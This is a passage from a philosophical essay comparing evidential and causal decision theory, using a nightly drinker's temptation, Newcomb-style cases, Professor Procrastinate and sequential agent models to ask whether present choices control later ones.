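The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested more directly whether people choose acts for what the acts indicate. In the cold-water experiment that Holton mentions, published in 1984, thirty-eight students held an arm in very cold water, exercised briefly, and then put the arm back in the water. Before the second attempt, they heard about two types of heart, one of which was linked to a longer life. The researchers told half of them that people with the healthier type could stand the cold for longer after exercise, and the other half that such people could stand it for less time.

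Of the 38 students, 27 changed their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, which for some of them meant taking their arm out sooner. Only nine admitted trying to do this, and the others were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy. So people will sometimes produce a sign of something they can't affect, but mostly when they don't notice themselves doing it. The drinker who refuses tonight because it would be a good sign does notice, so this experiment is weak evidence that she could motivate herself that way.

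Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment didn't require self-deception. Students imagined that they supported one party in a close election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on independent voters. The first group was more willing to vote, although a single vote would make just as little difference either way. They seem to have taken their own decision as a sign of what other supporters would do. The drinker might likewise treat tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on other nights, and she has the advantage that she will make those choices herself.

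In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Tversky tried Newcomb's problem on 40 students. One box held $20, and the other held either $250 or nothing, depending on a computer program's prediction of the student's choice. The program had supposedly been right about 85% of earlier participants. Under EDT, taking only the uncertain box has an expected value of $212.50, compared with $57.50 for taking both. Of the 40 students, 65% took only the uncertain box.

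Shafir and Tversky's results with the prisoner's dilemma make it doubtful that these students were following EDT. Of the players, 3% cooperated when they knew that the other person had defected, 16% when they knew that the other person had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Ainslie's audiences gave the same pattern of answers about the smoker. An evidentialist can explain this pattern, since her act is evidence about the other choice only while she is uncertain about it. But Shafir and Tversky suggest that many people don't think through what they would do in each case. They also describe "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something that they know they can't.

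How people choose doesn't settle how they should choose. A causalist can accept that most people take one box and reply that most people are making a mistake, as they do with many puzzles about probability. If people rarely think about what their choices indicate, that doesn't count against EDT either. Someone who has kept a diary of her drinking may have good evidence that one refusal tends to lead to others, but ignore it when she orders. If she then calculates with a D_n of zero, under EDT she should have the drink. The mistake is in her estimate of D_n, which she could correct by reading the diary.

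## Is evidential dependence on a present choice a form of control?

Suppose that, after reading her diary, the drinker expects to refuse on each of the next seven nights with probability 0.7 if she refuses tonight and 0.3 if she drinks. She might tell herself, "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future," which is Holton's wording of the thought that Ainslie attributes to people resisting temptation. Whether this is a claim about what she can control depends on why her choices are correlated and on what it takes to control a later choice.

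Her choices could be correlated for different reasons. In the craving version, refusing tonight weakens her craving on later nights. In the confidence version, her cravings stay the same, but refusing makes her more confident that she can refuse, which helps her do so. In the trait version, tonight's choice has no effect on later ones and only reveals whether she is a steady person.

Control over a later choice could also mean different things. The drinker has causal control if what she does now would help bring the choice about or prevent it. She has evidential control, if there is such a thing, whenever the probability of the choice varies with her present options, for whatever reason. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes deciding as settling whether to do something by considering reasons for and against it. On an account of control built on this description, the drinker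 controls tomorrow's choice only if she can settle tonight whether she will drink tomorrow.

| | Craving version | Confidence version | Trait version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of refusing under EDT | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Advantage of refusing under CDT | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Causal control over later choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidential control over later choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
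| Control by deciding | No | No | No |

EDT gives refusing the same value in every version because the probabilities are the same. Tonight she decides only whether to drink tonight, so the last row is not too strict, even if it looks that way. Refusing may make tomorrow's decision easier, but she will still have to make it. She could also resolve tonight to refuse tomorrow. But if she could count on that resolution, she would not need to refuse tonight, because she would most like to drink tonight and refuse from then on.

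Evidential control extends to much more than later choices. If the drinker's trait works like the runner's, refusing tonight raises the probability that she is steady from 0.25 to 0.75, so she would also have evidential control over her own character. If she has forgotten what she did last Tuesday, she would have some evidential control over that too. Someone who finds this absurd could restrict evidential control to the future, but the obvious reason for doing so is causal, since it is that present acts can affect the future and not the past.

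### Managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, meaning that it recommends acts for the sake of good news about matters the agent can't control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains the complaint as saying that EDT can favour an act that gives good news about the world even when the act makes the world worse. The trait version fits this description because refusing tonight leaves the drinker 0.25 worse off and prevents no later drinks.

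The complaint is easy to exaggerate, because EDT doesn't tell the drinker to take a pill that would merely convince her she will never drink again. She evaluates the pill using her current probabilities, and according to these, taking it would change her beliefs without making her any more likely to refuse a drink. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that EDT doesn't recommend this kind of self-deception.

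Lewis's charge also assumes that evidential control is not a real form of control. If it is, the drinker does control the later drinks, even in the trait version, so the charge can't show by itself that only causal control matters.

According to Gallow, an act can give news that the world is good, or news that the act itself is in a position to make the world better. He thinks the first kind of news is no reason to perform the act, but he treats the second kind differently. If the drinker learned that she is steady, that would be news of the first kind. Learning that her cravings fade quickly after a single refusal would be news of the second kind, because it concerns what refusing would achieve. A causalist might want to take account of the second kind even while ignoring the first.

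### Paying for a less alarming signal

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case in support of Lewis's charge. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will torture him if it lands tails and let him go if it lands heads. First he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. One round's light is bright and the other's is dim, but he doesn't know which comes first. He now sees a dim red light.

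Imagine 2,000 captives in this situation, half of whom the captors will torture. If nobody pays, the dim light is red for 900 of the 1,000 who will be tortured and for 100 of the 1,000 who will go free. Now suppose everyone who sees red pays. Of the 500 captives who face torture and see the dim light first, 450 see it red. Of the 500 who face torture and see it second, 450 have already paid to make it red, and 45 of the other 50 see red anyway. So 945 of the captives who face torture see the dim light red. The same calculation for those who will go free gives 50 + 95 = 145.

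| Choice on seeing red | Will be tortured and see dim red | Will go free and see dim red | Chance of torture given dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 900 | 100 | 0.900 |
| Pay | 945 | 145 | 0.867 |

If John cares enough about avoiding torture, EDT recommends paying. Yet the captors torture 1,000 people whether or not the captives pay. Paying only makes red lights more common, so each one is slightly weaker evidence of torture. CDT recommends keeping the dollar, which seems clearly right. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself, not from any desire he could notice beforehand. They accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's recommendation, but doubt that the requirement is correct, partly because it can rule out every option.

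Like the drinker's case, this one relies on a correlation between one person's choices at different times and needs no mysterious predictor. But the correlation that matters to John is between his present choice and a possible earlier one. If this is the first round, paying affects only the next light and gives him no evidence about the coin. Paying is good news because this might be the second round, in which case he may already have paid to make this light red. John also doesn't care about his other choice for its own sake, whereas the drinker does care about her later drinks, and people like her who refuse tonight do have fewer of them.

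The case is a reason to doubt EDT as a general theory, and anyone who would refuse a drink tonight only on the basis of EDT should take the case seriously. But it doesn't show that the drinker is wrong to care about what tonight's choice indicates about later ones.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare it with a case where a later choice does matter. An agent is about to face Newcomb's problem, and the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. An evidentialist knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find a million dollars. So she pays. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling because paying stops her from later making a choice she now thinks is worse. A causalist can agree that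 paying gives her causal control over her later choice, but would see no point in using that control.

### Later selves as other agents

Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causalist view of later choices in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, in response to another of Ahmed's sequences. An agent first faces Newcomb's problem with nothing in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. She then bets on whether the predictor was right about her. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

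| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| Two boxes, then bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 |

The second sequence is better by $50 in both columns. But if the agent trusts the predictor, CDT will later tell her to bet that the prediction was right, and Schwarz's preferred version of CDT tells her to take one box before that. Ahmed concludes that causalists can't defend two-boxing by saying that an agent should never choose an option she knows is worse than another, since they allow her to do this over a sequence of choices.

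Schwarz replies that the agent never has the better sequence available as a single option, because at each stage she directly controls only her current choice. "Your future acts should be treated like the acts of another agent," he writes. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone.

This still allows for causal control. In the craving and confidence versions, the drinker can influence tomorrow's choice much as she could influence a friend's. Schwarz rules out treating tomorrow's refusal as part of what the drinker is choosing tonight. But an evidentialist may accept the comparison with other agents and reply that another agent's choice can also depend on hers in a way that matters.

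### Twins

This reply is most persuasive in an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Two perfect copies of a deterministic AI system are in identical rooms, far apart. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand dollars for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Neither can affect the other, but both are certain to do the same thing, so if one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's.

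Suppose one copy starts out 99% sure that the other will take the thousand. Under CDT, sending the million is then worth $10,000 (1% of a million) and taking the thousand is worth $11,000. But the copy knows that if it sends a million, it will also receive a million. Carlsmith objects that these are amounts the copy shouldn't expect to get. He concludes that each copy can in effect control what the other does. He finds this extremely weird but thinks ignoring it would be a mistake.

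The example is persuasive largely because it has features that the drinker's case lacks. The copies can't make different choices, but the drinker could drink tonight and refuse tomorrow, which is the outcome she would like best. Carlsmith points out that the correlation is less certain if one copy sees a light showing that the other has already chosen, because the copies are then responding to different information. The drinker will be in a similar position tomorrow, when she remembers what she did tonight. The prizes also make the copies' decision unusually easy. EDT favours sending the million if this raises the probability of receiving a million by more than 0.001, while the drinker needs more than one extra refusal.

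Carlsmith's objection to CDT's numbers applies to her. In the trait version, she evaluates refusing under CDT as if she would have 3.5 later drinks, although she would expect only 2.1 if she refused. A causalist can answer that the purpose of using 3.5 for both acts is to measure how much difference the act itself makes, not to forecast what will happen if she refuses. The twins case shows how strange this method can seem when a correlation is perfect, but not how much weight an imperfect correlation deserves.

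### Bets on the past

Ahmed has an argument for EDT that uses neither twins nor predictors. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out one version. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that she will keep it down:

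| | The past guarantees arm down | The past doesn't guarantee arm down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, the past can't have guaranteed that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1. If she keeps it down, she is certain to win $1. But she can't affect the past, and raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, so the usual versions of CDT recommend raising it. Ahmed and Kment agree that she should keep it down.

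In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses this case to support an alternative to the usual picture of choice, in which the past is a single road that forks when we decide. He suggests that an agent chooses between roads that were separate from the start, each with its own past and future. On Ahmed's picture, the drinker chooses tonight between whole courses of events, and the ones in which she refuses tend to include more refusals later.

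The bettor knows exactly what the relevant part of the past is, given each act. The drinker knows only that refusing tonight tends to go with refusing tomorrow, since some of the roads on which she refuses tonight lead to a drink tomorrow. The picture also relates her to her upbringing in the same way as to her later choices, because both vary with the road. It may explain why she should take the evidence into account, but it doesn't identify anything she has more control over than her own past.

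Kment accepts Ahmed's conclusion about the bet without accepting EDT in general. He proposes that an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts her decision doesn't affect determine her act, use CDT on the opposite assumption, and take a weighted average. Suppose the weights are simply the drinker's probabilities for the two assumptions, and her other probabilities are the same under both. If d is her confidence that such facts determine tonight's choice, the advantage of refusing in the trait version is

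0.45d − 0.25(1 − d) = 0.7d − 0.25

She should then refuse if she is more than about 36% confident. Many people would find it odd if the decision to have a drink depended on whether determinism is true, though Kment could reply that what we can learn about the past from a choice also depends on this.

### Causation from the agent's standpoint

So far, both sides have treated causation and evidence as different things, so that one can be present without the other. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that they are the same from the standpoint of someone making a choice. He models his view on Lewis's account of chance, which holds that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowing about it should guide how confident we are. Price similarly thinks that nothing deserves to be called causation unless knowing about it should guide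 what we do. On his view, "this act causes that outcome" means that an agent deciding whether to perform the act should treat it as evidence for the outcome.

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor can see the future, Price recommends one-boxing and is willing to say that the choice causes the money to be in the opaque box, though he doesn't insist on the word "causes". A causalist may prefer to keep the ordinary meaning of causation, but then has to explain why causation in that sense should guide action when the evidence favors a different choice. Price notes that Lewis called the dispute "hopelessly deadlocked", which suggests that Lewis had no such explanation.

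According to Price, the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer differs from Newcomb's problem. He reasons that if a random device decided who smoked, the people assigned not to smoke would be no less likely to have the gene, so an agent is wrong to treat her own choice as evidence about it. But people assigned by a device to take one box would still get rich if the predictor could foresee what the device would do.

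The same test applies to the drinker if a coin decides whether she drinks tonight. If the coin made her refuse, her later cravings would still weaken in the craving version, but in the trait version her refusal would be no evidence about whether she is steady. Price would therefore side with the causalist in the trait version and say that the 0.45 advantage rests on a mistake about the evidence. That verdict depends on his view that a deliberating agent should see her act as uncaused, which is close to the requirement that Ahmed and Schwarz reject.

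The confidence version is awkward for the test. If the drinker knew that a coin had made her refuse, the refusal would do little for her confidence and might no longer be connected with what she does on later nights. But when she refuses of her own accord, the effect is real. Price warns that a random mechanism can have effects of its own that interfere with the test, and this looks like an example.

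### When a prediction about oneself is also a cause

The confidence version is closest to Ainslie's theory, in which a person's choice tonight changes what she expects of herself, and so how much she stands to gain by resisting next time. Ainslie calls this "diagnostic thinking that is also causal", and suggests that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are applying the same habit of thought to an unfamiliar case.

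Ainslie also uses this idea to explain why people feel that their choices are free even if everything has a cause. They can only guess at what they will do, and their guesses alter the incentives they will face, so they are taking part in a process whose outcome they can't foresee. On this view, the drinker controls her later choices partly by predicting them.

In the nightly-drink case as described so far, each drink does the same harm however many others she has, so confidence about Friday gives her no reason to refuse on Thursday. Suppose instead that she will lose 0.25 units of utility by refusing tomorrow, but gain 1 if she also refuses every night after that. Refusing tomorrow is then worthwhile only if she is more than 25% confident that she will keep it up. If a drink tonight would lower that confidence from 40% to 20%, it would lead her to drink tomorrow as well. If her confidence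 would fall from 90% to 70%, she would still refuse. The same drop in confidence can therefore change the choice of someone who is close to giving up without affecting someone who isn't.

Confidence might also help more directly, by encouraging her to try harder. The benefits of refusing on different nights can then add up as before, and a causalist can count whatever part of the dependence arises this way. For CDT to recommend refusing, that part must still account for more than one of the 2.8 extra refusals, and the bundling experiments don't show whether the real effect is that large.

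This kind of causal control relies on evidence, because her confidence rises only if she takes tonight's refusal as a sign of what she is like. Someone who already knew her character perfectly would get no such benefit. Misleading evidence could work just as well as good evidence. If the drinker refuses on an easy night and wrongly concludes that she has a strong will, a causalist can count the later refusals that this mistake produces. A causalist can also count the pleasure of discovering that she has a strong will, since refusing causes the discovery. But a causalist can't count the strong will itself, or any later refusals that it would have produced anyway.

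### Foreseeing a choice and making it

Price's view of deliberation draws on the idea that an agent can't predict what she will do while deciding whether to do it. Hieronymi disagrees. She thinks prediction and decision answer different questions. The drinker can ask whether she will drink tomorrow, just as she could ask this about anyone else, and evidence bears on the answer. She can also ask whether to drink tomorrow, and reasons for and against drinking bear on that answer.

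Predicting that one will do something doesn't settle whether to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in someone's brain and announced that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. However sure she is that they will succeed, to walk intentionally she still has to decide to, because of something that seems to count in favour of walking.

A prediction about one's own decision needn't get in the way of making it. Suppose a trusted friend assures a woman that she will decide to adopt a child. The woman believes her friend, though she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way that will persuade her. As she comes to see them that way, she grows more confident in the prediction, and she doesn't need to set it aside in order to decide. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues against a complete ban on using predictions about oneself in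 deliberation.

Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that one's efforts cannot affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever she does, so there is no point in her trying to decide the outcome, even though it is uncertain. Someone who is sure she will marry her partner, by contrast, is certain of an outcome that still depends on her decision.

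This distinction helps explain Ainslie's story of the angel and the smoker. The angel's message makes the smoker's future both certain and unaffected by today's choice. Another smoker could be just as certain that she will never smoke again because she is certain that she will refuse today and that refusing will help her refuse later. She would have no reason to conclude that she might as well smoke now.

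The evidential account of control has trouble with this second smoker. She is certain that she will refuse today, so under the usual definition of conditional probability, the probabilities of her later choices given that she smokes today are undefined. She therefore can't say that those probabilities vary with her options. Yet she seems to have more control over her later choices than someone who is unsure what she will do.

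Hieronymi also sees later selves differently from Schwarz. She agrees that a person sometimes has to plan around a bad decision she expects to make, as Professor Procrastinate does when he expects to put off writing a review. But she regards this as a defect of agency, a failure of unity in the person. When all goes well, someone who thinks it best to do something next week can count on herself to do it. Schwarz's rule identifies what the drinker can directly control tonight, but on Hieronymi's view, having to treat tomorrow's drinker as somebody else would still be a kind of weakness, because the drinker would lack that unity.

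### Following EDT without claiming control

EDT's formula has no term for control over later choices, so an evidentialist can follow its advice without believing in evidential control. Price quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who in 1981 defended one-boxing by recommending that we act as if the choice could influence the prediction, though he didn't believe that it could. In the trait version, the drinker could likewise say that her choice tonight controls only whether she drinks tonight, and that she would rather learn that she had refused. A causalist will still ask why she should give up 0.25 for news about refusals that she isn't producing. Calling the connection control wouldn't answer that question, because the disagreement is about whether this kind of dependence gives her a reason to act.

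Even if she accepts EDT, she still needs to know why her choices are correlated. Suppose the bar might close early and leave her no choice tonight. In the craving version, a night without a drink would make later refusals easier even if she had not chosen it. In the trait version, an unchosen night without a drink would give her no evidence about herself. EDT assigns refusing the same value in both versions, but it gives her a reason to hope that the bar is shut only in the craving version.

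## Should an agent treat its later choices as options or as events to predict?

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If he accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would never get round to it.

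Holly Smith introduced this case in 1978. Accepting and writing the review is the best thing Procrastinate can do, which suggests that he should accept. But accepting would lead to the worst outcome, which suggests that he should decline. He has to decide whether to treat writing the review as something he can choose or can only predict. The nightly drinker faces the same problem when she thinks about tomorrow.

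### Actualism and possibilism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. Actualists compare what would happen if Procrastinate accepted with what would happen if he declined, and conclude that he should decline. Possibilists think he should do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life, and conclude that he should accept. Both sides can agree that he is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether that ability matters to what he should do now.

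Possibilists have to say that Procrastinate should accept the review, however terrible the result would be if he didn't write it. They reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline if he won't write it. On the actualist view, by contrast, people can escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but an actualist has to say that he should kill one today.

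Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy, which bores him. He is able to play video games tonight and still give the money tomorrow, and that would be just as good as reading and then giving. So possibilists have to permit the video games, even though playing them would lead him to keep the money. Actualists can say he should read, because reading would change what he does tomorrow.

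The actualists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept both verdicts about Procrastinate. He should accept and write if he is choosing between sequences of acts, but he should decline if he is choosing only between accepting and declining. He can't follow both verdicts, but if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he should have declined. The drawback of this view is that he should accept and write even though it isn't true that he should accept.

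On a third view, securitism, a later act counts as an option only if the agent can now secure it, which roughly means that she could form an intention now that would lead her to perform the act when the time came. In the original case, nothing Procrastinate could intend today would get the review written, so he should decline. In another version, if he accepted, he would do so only to let the student down, but he would write the review if he decided today to accept and write it. Securitists then say that he should accept and write it, while simple actualists still say that he should decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, securitism is partly motivated by the idea that we should treat the parts of our future we can't secure as we treat other people's futures. Schwarz makes a similar comparison in defending CDT.

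These views all concern what an agent would do if she acted a certain way, whereas EDT uses the probability of what she will do given that she acts that way. If a lasting trait explains all the drinker's choices, she would do the same thing tomorrow whether or not she drinks tonight. An actualist would then see no reason for her to refuse. So actualists and evidentialists can disagree about what she should do tonight, even though both predict her later choices.

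### Options as present decisions

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) argues that an agent's options are only the decisions she can make now. He thinks that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Decisions meet these conditions, at least if what we can decide depends only on what we believe and want. Ordinary actions don't meet them. For example, a hiker may be able to cross a fast-flowing creek but seriously doubt that she can, and it would be odd to call her irrational for turning back.

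On this view, Procrastinate can decide to accept or decide to decline. Bratman's theory of intention implies that he can't decide to accept and write the review if he believes he wouldn't follow through. Even if he could, the decision would have low expected utility, because he still wouldn't write the review. So he should decide to decline. Hedden thinks Procrastinate may still be open to criticism if he is weak-willed, because he lacks "the ability to control your future selves through your present decisions".

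If only present decisions can be rational or irrational, a sequence of choices can't be irrational as a whole. Hedden uses this to reject arguments that people are irrational because their choices over time add up to a guaranteed loss. Schwarz responds to Ahmed's sequence of bets in much the same way.

Hedden states expected utility in its evidential form but says that the difference between EDT and CDT doesn't affect his argument. The difference does affect the drinker, who might be able to decide tonight to drink now and refuse from then on, which is the course she would like best. Under EDT, the value of this decision depends on what she expects to do after making it. If she expects to have 4.9 drinks over the next seven nights, as she would after any other decision to drink tonight, the decision is worth −0.975, and deciding to refuse is still better.

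### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with a preference that will reverse, and Thoma's coffee break example illustrates them. Before the break, a viewer most wants to watch one episode, and she prefers watching none to watching two. Once she has watched one, she will want to watch another.

A myopic chooser acts on her present preferences without considering how they will change. She watches the first episode, meaning to stop there, and then watches the second. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices from her later preferences and chooses accordingly. She sees that one episode would lead to two, so she watches none. A resolute chooser watches one episode and then sticks to her plan, even though by then she wants another.

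Bermúdez notes that sophisticated choice fits classical decision theory but resolute choice doesn't, because resolute choice gives weight to preferences the agent no longer has. Resolute choice resembles possibilism, though a possibilist would recommend the plan even to someone who was sure to break it.

In *Self-Prediction and Self-Control* (2018), Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne object that resolute choice is available only to people with perfect self-control, who are rare. As Pettigrew explains, they also object that the standard account of sophisticated choice wrongly assumes the agent can be certain she will follow her later preferences. People know that they sometimes resist temptation, so they shouldn't be certain. Peterson and Vallentyne propose that the agent should still treat her later choices as events to predict, but should assign them probabilities.

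Suppose that before the break the viewer values watching one episode at 10, watching none at 4 and watching two at 0. If q is the probability that she will stop after one, starting is worth 10q, so she should start if q is above 0.4. Standard sophisticated choice sets q at 0, and a perfectly resolute chooser can set it at 1.

Evidentialists and causalists can disagree about which q to use. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has enough willpower to stop. Starting an episode during a work break would be a sign of weak willpower and would lower her estimate to 30%. EDT uses 30%, values starting at 3, and recommends watching nothing. If starting has no effect on her willpower, CDT uses 50%, values starting at 5, and recommends starting.

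Peterson and Vallentyne's approach suits the evidential argument for refusing a drink, because that argument needs the drinker to be unsure what she will do. Here are three ways in which she might think about the next seven nights:

| How she thinks of the later nights | Later drinks if she refuses tonight | Later drinks if she drinks tonight | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can settle tonight that she will refuse on all of them | 0 | 0 | Drinking |
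| Her later preferences are certain to make her drink | 7 | 7 | Drinking |
| She can only give probabilities, which depend on tonight's choice | 2.1 | 4.9 | Refusing |

The agent drinks tonight whether she is certain she will refuse later drinks or certain she won't. If refusing the later drinks were an option she could take now, she would take it and still drink tonight.

### Is it legitimate to predict one's own choices?

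Like Hieronymi, Alan Hájek denies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. Even if they are wrong, the drinker can still give a probability to drinking tomorrow, because she is deliberating only about tonight's drink.

Someone who predicts how she will behave may also seem to be avoiding responsibility for a choice that is hers to make. Stephen White takes this moral worry seriously in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, but he points out that people who know they are prone to procrastination or anger also have a responsibility to manage themselves, which they can't do without predicting their own behavior.

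Hieronymi discusses an example of White's that helps separate good uses of prediction from bad ones. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has just told him one, and he reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it now and impress some popular people. In another version, he tells the secret now because he expects he would otherwise tell it later, when it would do far more harm. His prediction is much the same in both versions, but he uses it as an excuse to get something he wants only in the first. White proposes that people shouldn't take advantage of their own expected failings in this way. Hieronymi would instead say that Pierre shouldn't act now on the kind of reason he thinks would be a bad one later.

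Neither EDT nor CDT includes a rule like this. Under either theory, a dieter who expects to give up her diet next week can treat that as a reason to have pizza today, if a few days of dieting would do her no good. The drinker doesn't need this excuse, because she wants tonight's drink whatever she does later. If she refuses it on evidential grounds, her reason for resisting is a prediction about herself.

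### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

Everitt and colleagues asked how to extend EDT from a single choice to a series. Their agent alternates between acting and observing what happens. It follows a policy π, which is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation and u(e) its utility. One extension conditions only on the next action:

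V_action(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V_action(h, a, e)]

The other also conditions on the agent following π from then on:

V_policy(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, π later) × [u(e) + V_policy(h, a, e)]

In both formulas, the last term is the value of continuing with π after observing e, and it is zero at the end of the agent's life. Both versions require a policy that the agent would still judge best at every later point. They differ in whether the agent treats only its next action as evidence or also the kind of agent it is.

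Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Being ill from the parasite has a utility of −10, and petting a kitten adds 1. Petting doesn't cause infection but is a sign of it, so EDT recommends not petting, as with the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. In the sequential version, the agent can first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4, and the doctor removes the parasite if the agent has it.

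In a hypothetical group of 100 agents that don't see the doctor, 50 are infected. All 50 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 40 of them don't pet it. Only 10 of the infected agents meet one, and 2 of those don't pet it. The other 40 infected agents meet no kitten and fall ill.

An agent that has met a kitten and doesn't pet it therefore has a 2 in 42 chance of being infected, so its expected utility from then on is about −0.48. Under action-based EDT, an agent that skips the doctor has a 40% chance of meeting no kitten and falling ill, so skipping is worth

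0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.29

This is worse than paying 4, so the agent sees the doctor.

Policy-based EDT considers only the agents whose actions match the whole policy of skipping the doctor and then answering "no" to the second choice. All 42 that met a kitten and didn't pet it match. In the model, agents that meet no kitten also make a second choice, which has no consequences, and they answer "no" half the time. So only 20 of those 40 match, and the chance of meeting no kitten falls from 40% to 20 in 62, or about 32%. The value of skipping the doctor rises:

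| | See the doctor | Skip the doctor and don't pet | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based EDT | −4 | −4.29 | See the doctor |
| Policy-based EDT | −4 | −3.55 | Skip the doctor |

Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-based agent takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as a sign that it is healthy. That is a good reason for the two theories to diverge, but it doesn't produce the difference in this calculation, because the formula conditions on what the agent does, not on what it would have done if it had met a kitten. If agents that met no kitten had no second choice to make, all 40 would match the policy, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12, and both forms of EDT would recommend the doctor. An agent that could condition on its disposition not to pet would put its chance of infection at 20%, since 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have that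 disposition. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −2.

CDT has only one sequential form. It treats an action as an intervention that cuts the action off from its usual causes, so the agent learns nothing about its hidden state from the action it is considering. Intervening on later actions too changes nothing, because those interventions also reveal nothing about the hidden state and come too late to affect the next observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next observation has the same probability with or without these interventions. A causal agent can still learn from its past actions. In the parasite example, it values skipping the doctor at −4.4, so it sees the doctor, but it would pet a kitten if it met one.

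Neither sequential form of EDT captures the argument for refusing tonight's drink. In both, the policy fixes what the agent does later, so refusing tonight can't be evidence that the drinker will refuse tomorrow. Her argument requires a formula that conditions on the next action and then weights each later choice b by its probability. If h′ is the history after a and e, this is

V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + Σ_b P(b | h′) × V(h′, b)]

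with every outcome measured by tonight's preferences. This is close to what Peterson and Vallentyne recommend, and it makes her later choices events to predict.

### How the reason to refuse can unravel

Suppose the drinker knows that she will be tempted to drink every night for exactly eight nights, and that she will follow EDT each time.

The last two nights work like Jo's two days before the exam. On night 8, refusing can't be evidence about later choices because there are none, so she drinks. If she is certain on night 7 that she will drink on night 8 whatever she does now, D_1 is zero, and she drinks on night 7 too.

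The same reasoning applies to every earlier night. If she is certain that she will drink on all later nights whatever she does now, every D_n is zero and EDT recommends drinking now. She reasons by backward induction from night 8, using each result to settle the choice before it, and concludes that she should drink on night 1.

An evidentialist might have refused for most of the week if she had been less sure that she would follow EDT. Knowing that she will follow it, like knowing how strong her craving is, can remove the evidence that tonight's choice would otherwise give her.

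The argument reaches night 1 only if she is certain on each night that she will follow EDT on every later night, and that she will still be certain of this when those nights come. She also has to remain certain on the supposition that she refuses tonight, which is hard to justify. According to the argument, an agent who follows EDT drinks tonight, so a refusal would suggest that she doesn't always follow EDT, and might then be a sign that she will refuse tomorrow as well.

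Everitt and colleagues avoid undefined conditional probabilities by requiring the agent's model of itself to give every action a nonzero probability. But a small chance of refusing tonight isn't enough to restore her reason to refuse. Refusing tonight must also be connected with what she will do later.

### What stops the unravelling

Suppose she suspects that a lasting trait, rather than calculation, will settle what she does on the later nights. If so, her later choices will all match tonight's. If calculation settles them, tonight's choice makes no difference to them. Let c be her probability that the trait will settle them, and suppose it is the same whether she refuses or drinks. Then D_n is c for every later night, and with N later nights EDT recommends refusing if

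c × N > 1

With seven later nights, she needs c to be more than 1/7, or about 14%, and with a hundred, more than 1%. This holds even if she is sure that calculating would lead her to drink on every later night.

The reason to refuse still disappears towards the end. If c is 0.2, she refuses on the first two of the eight nights, is indifferent on the third, and drinks on the rest.

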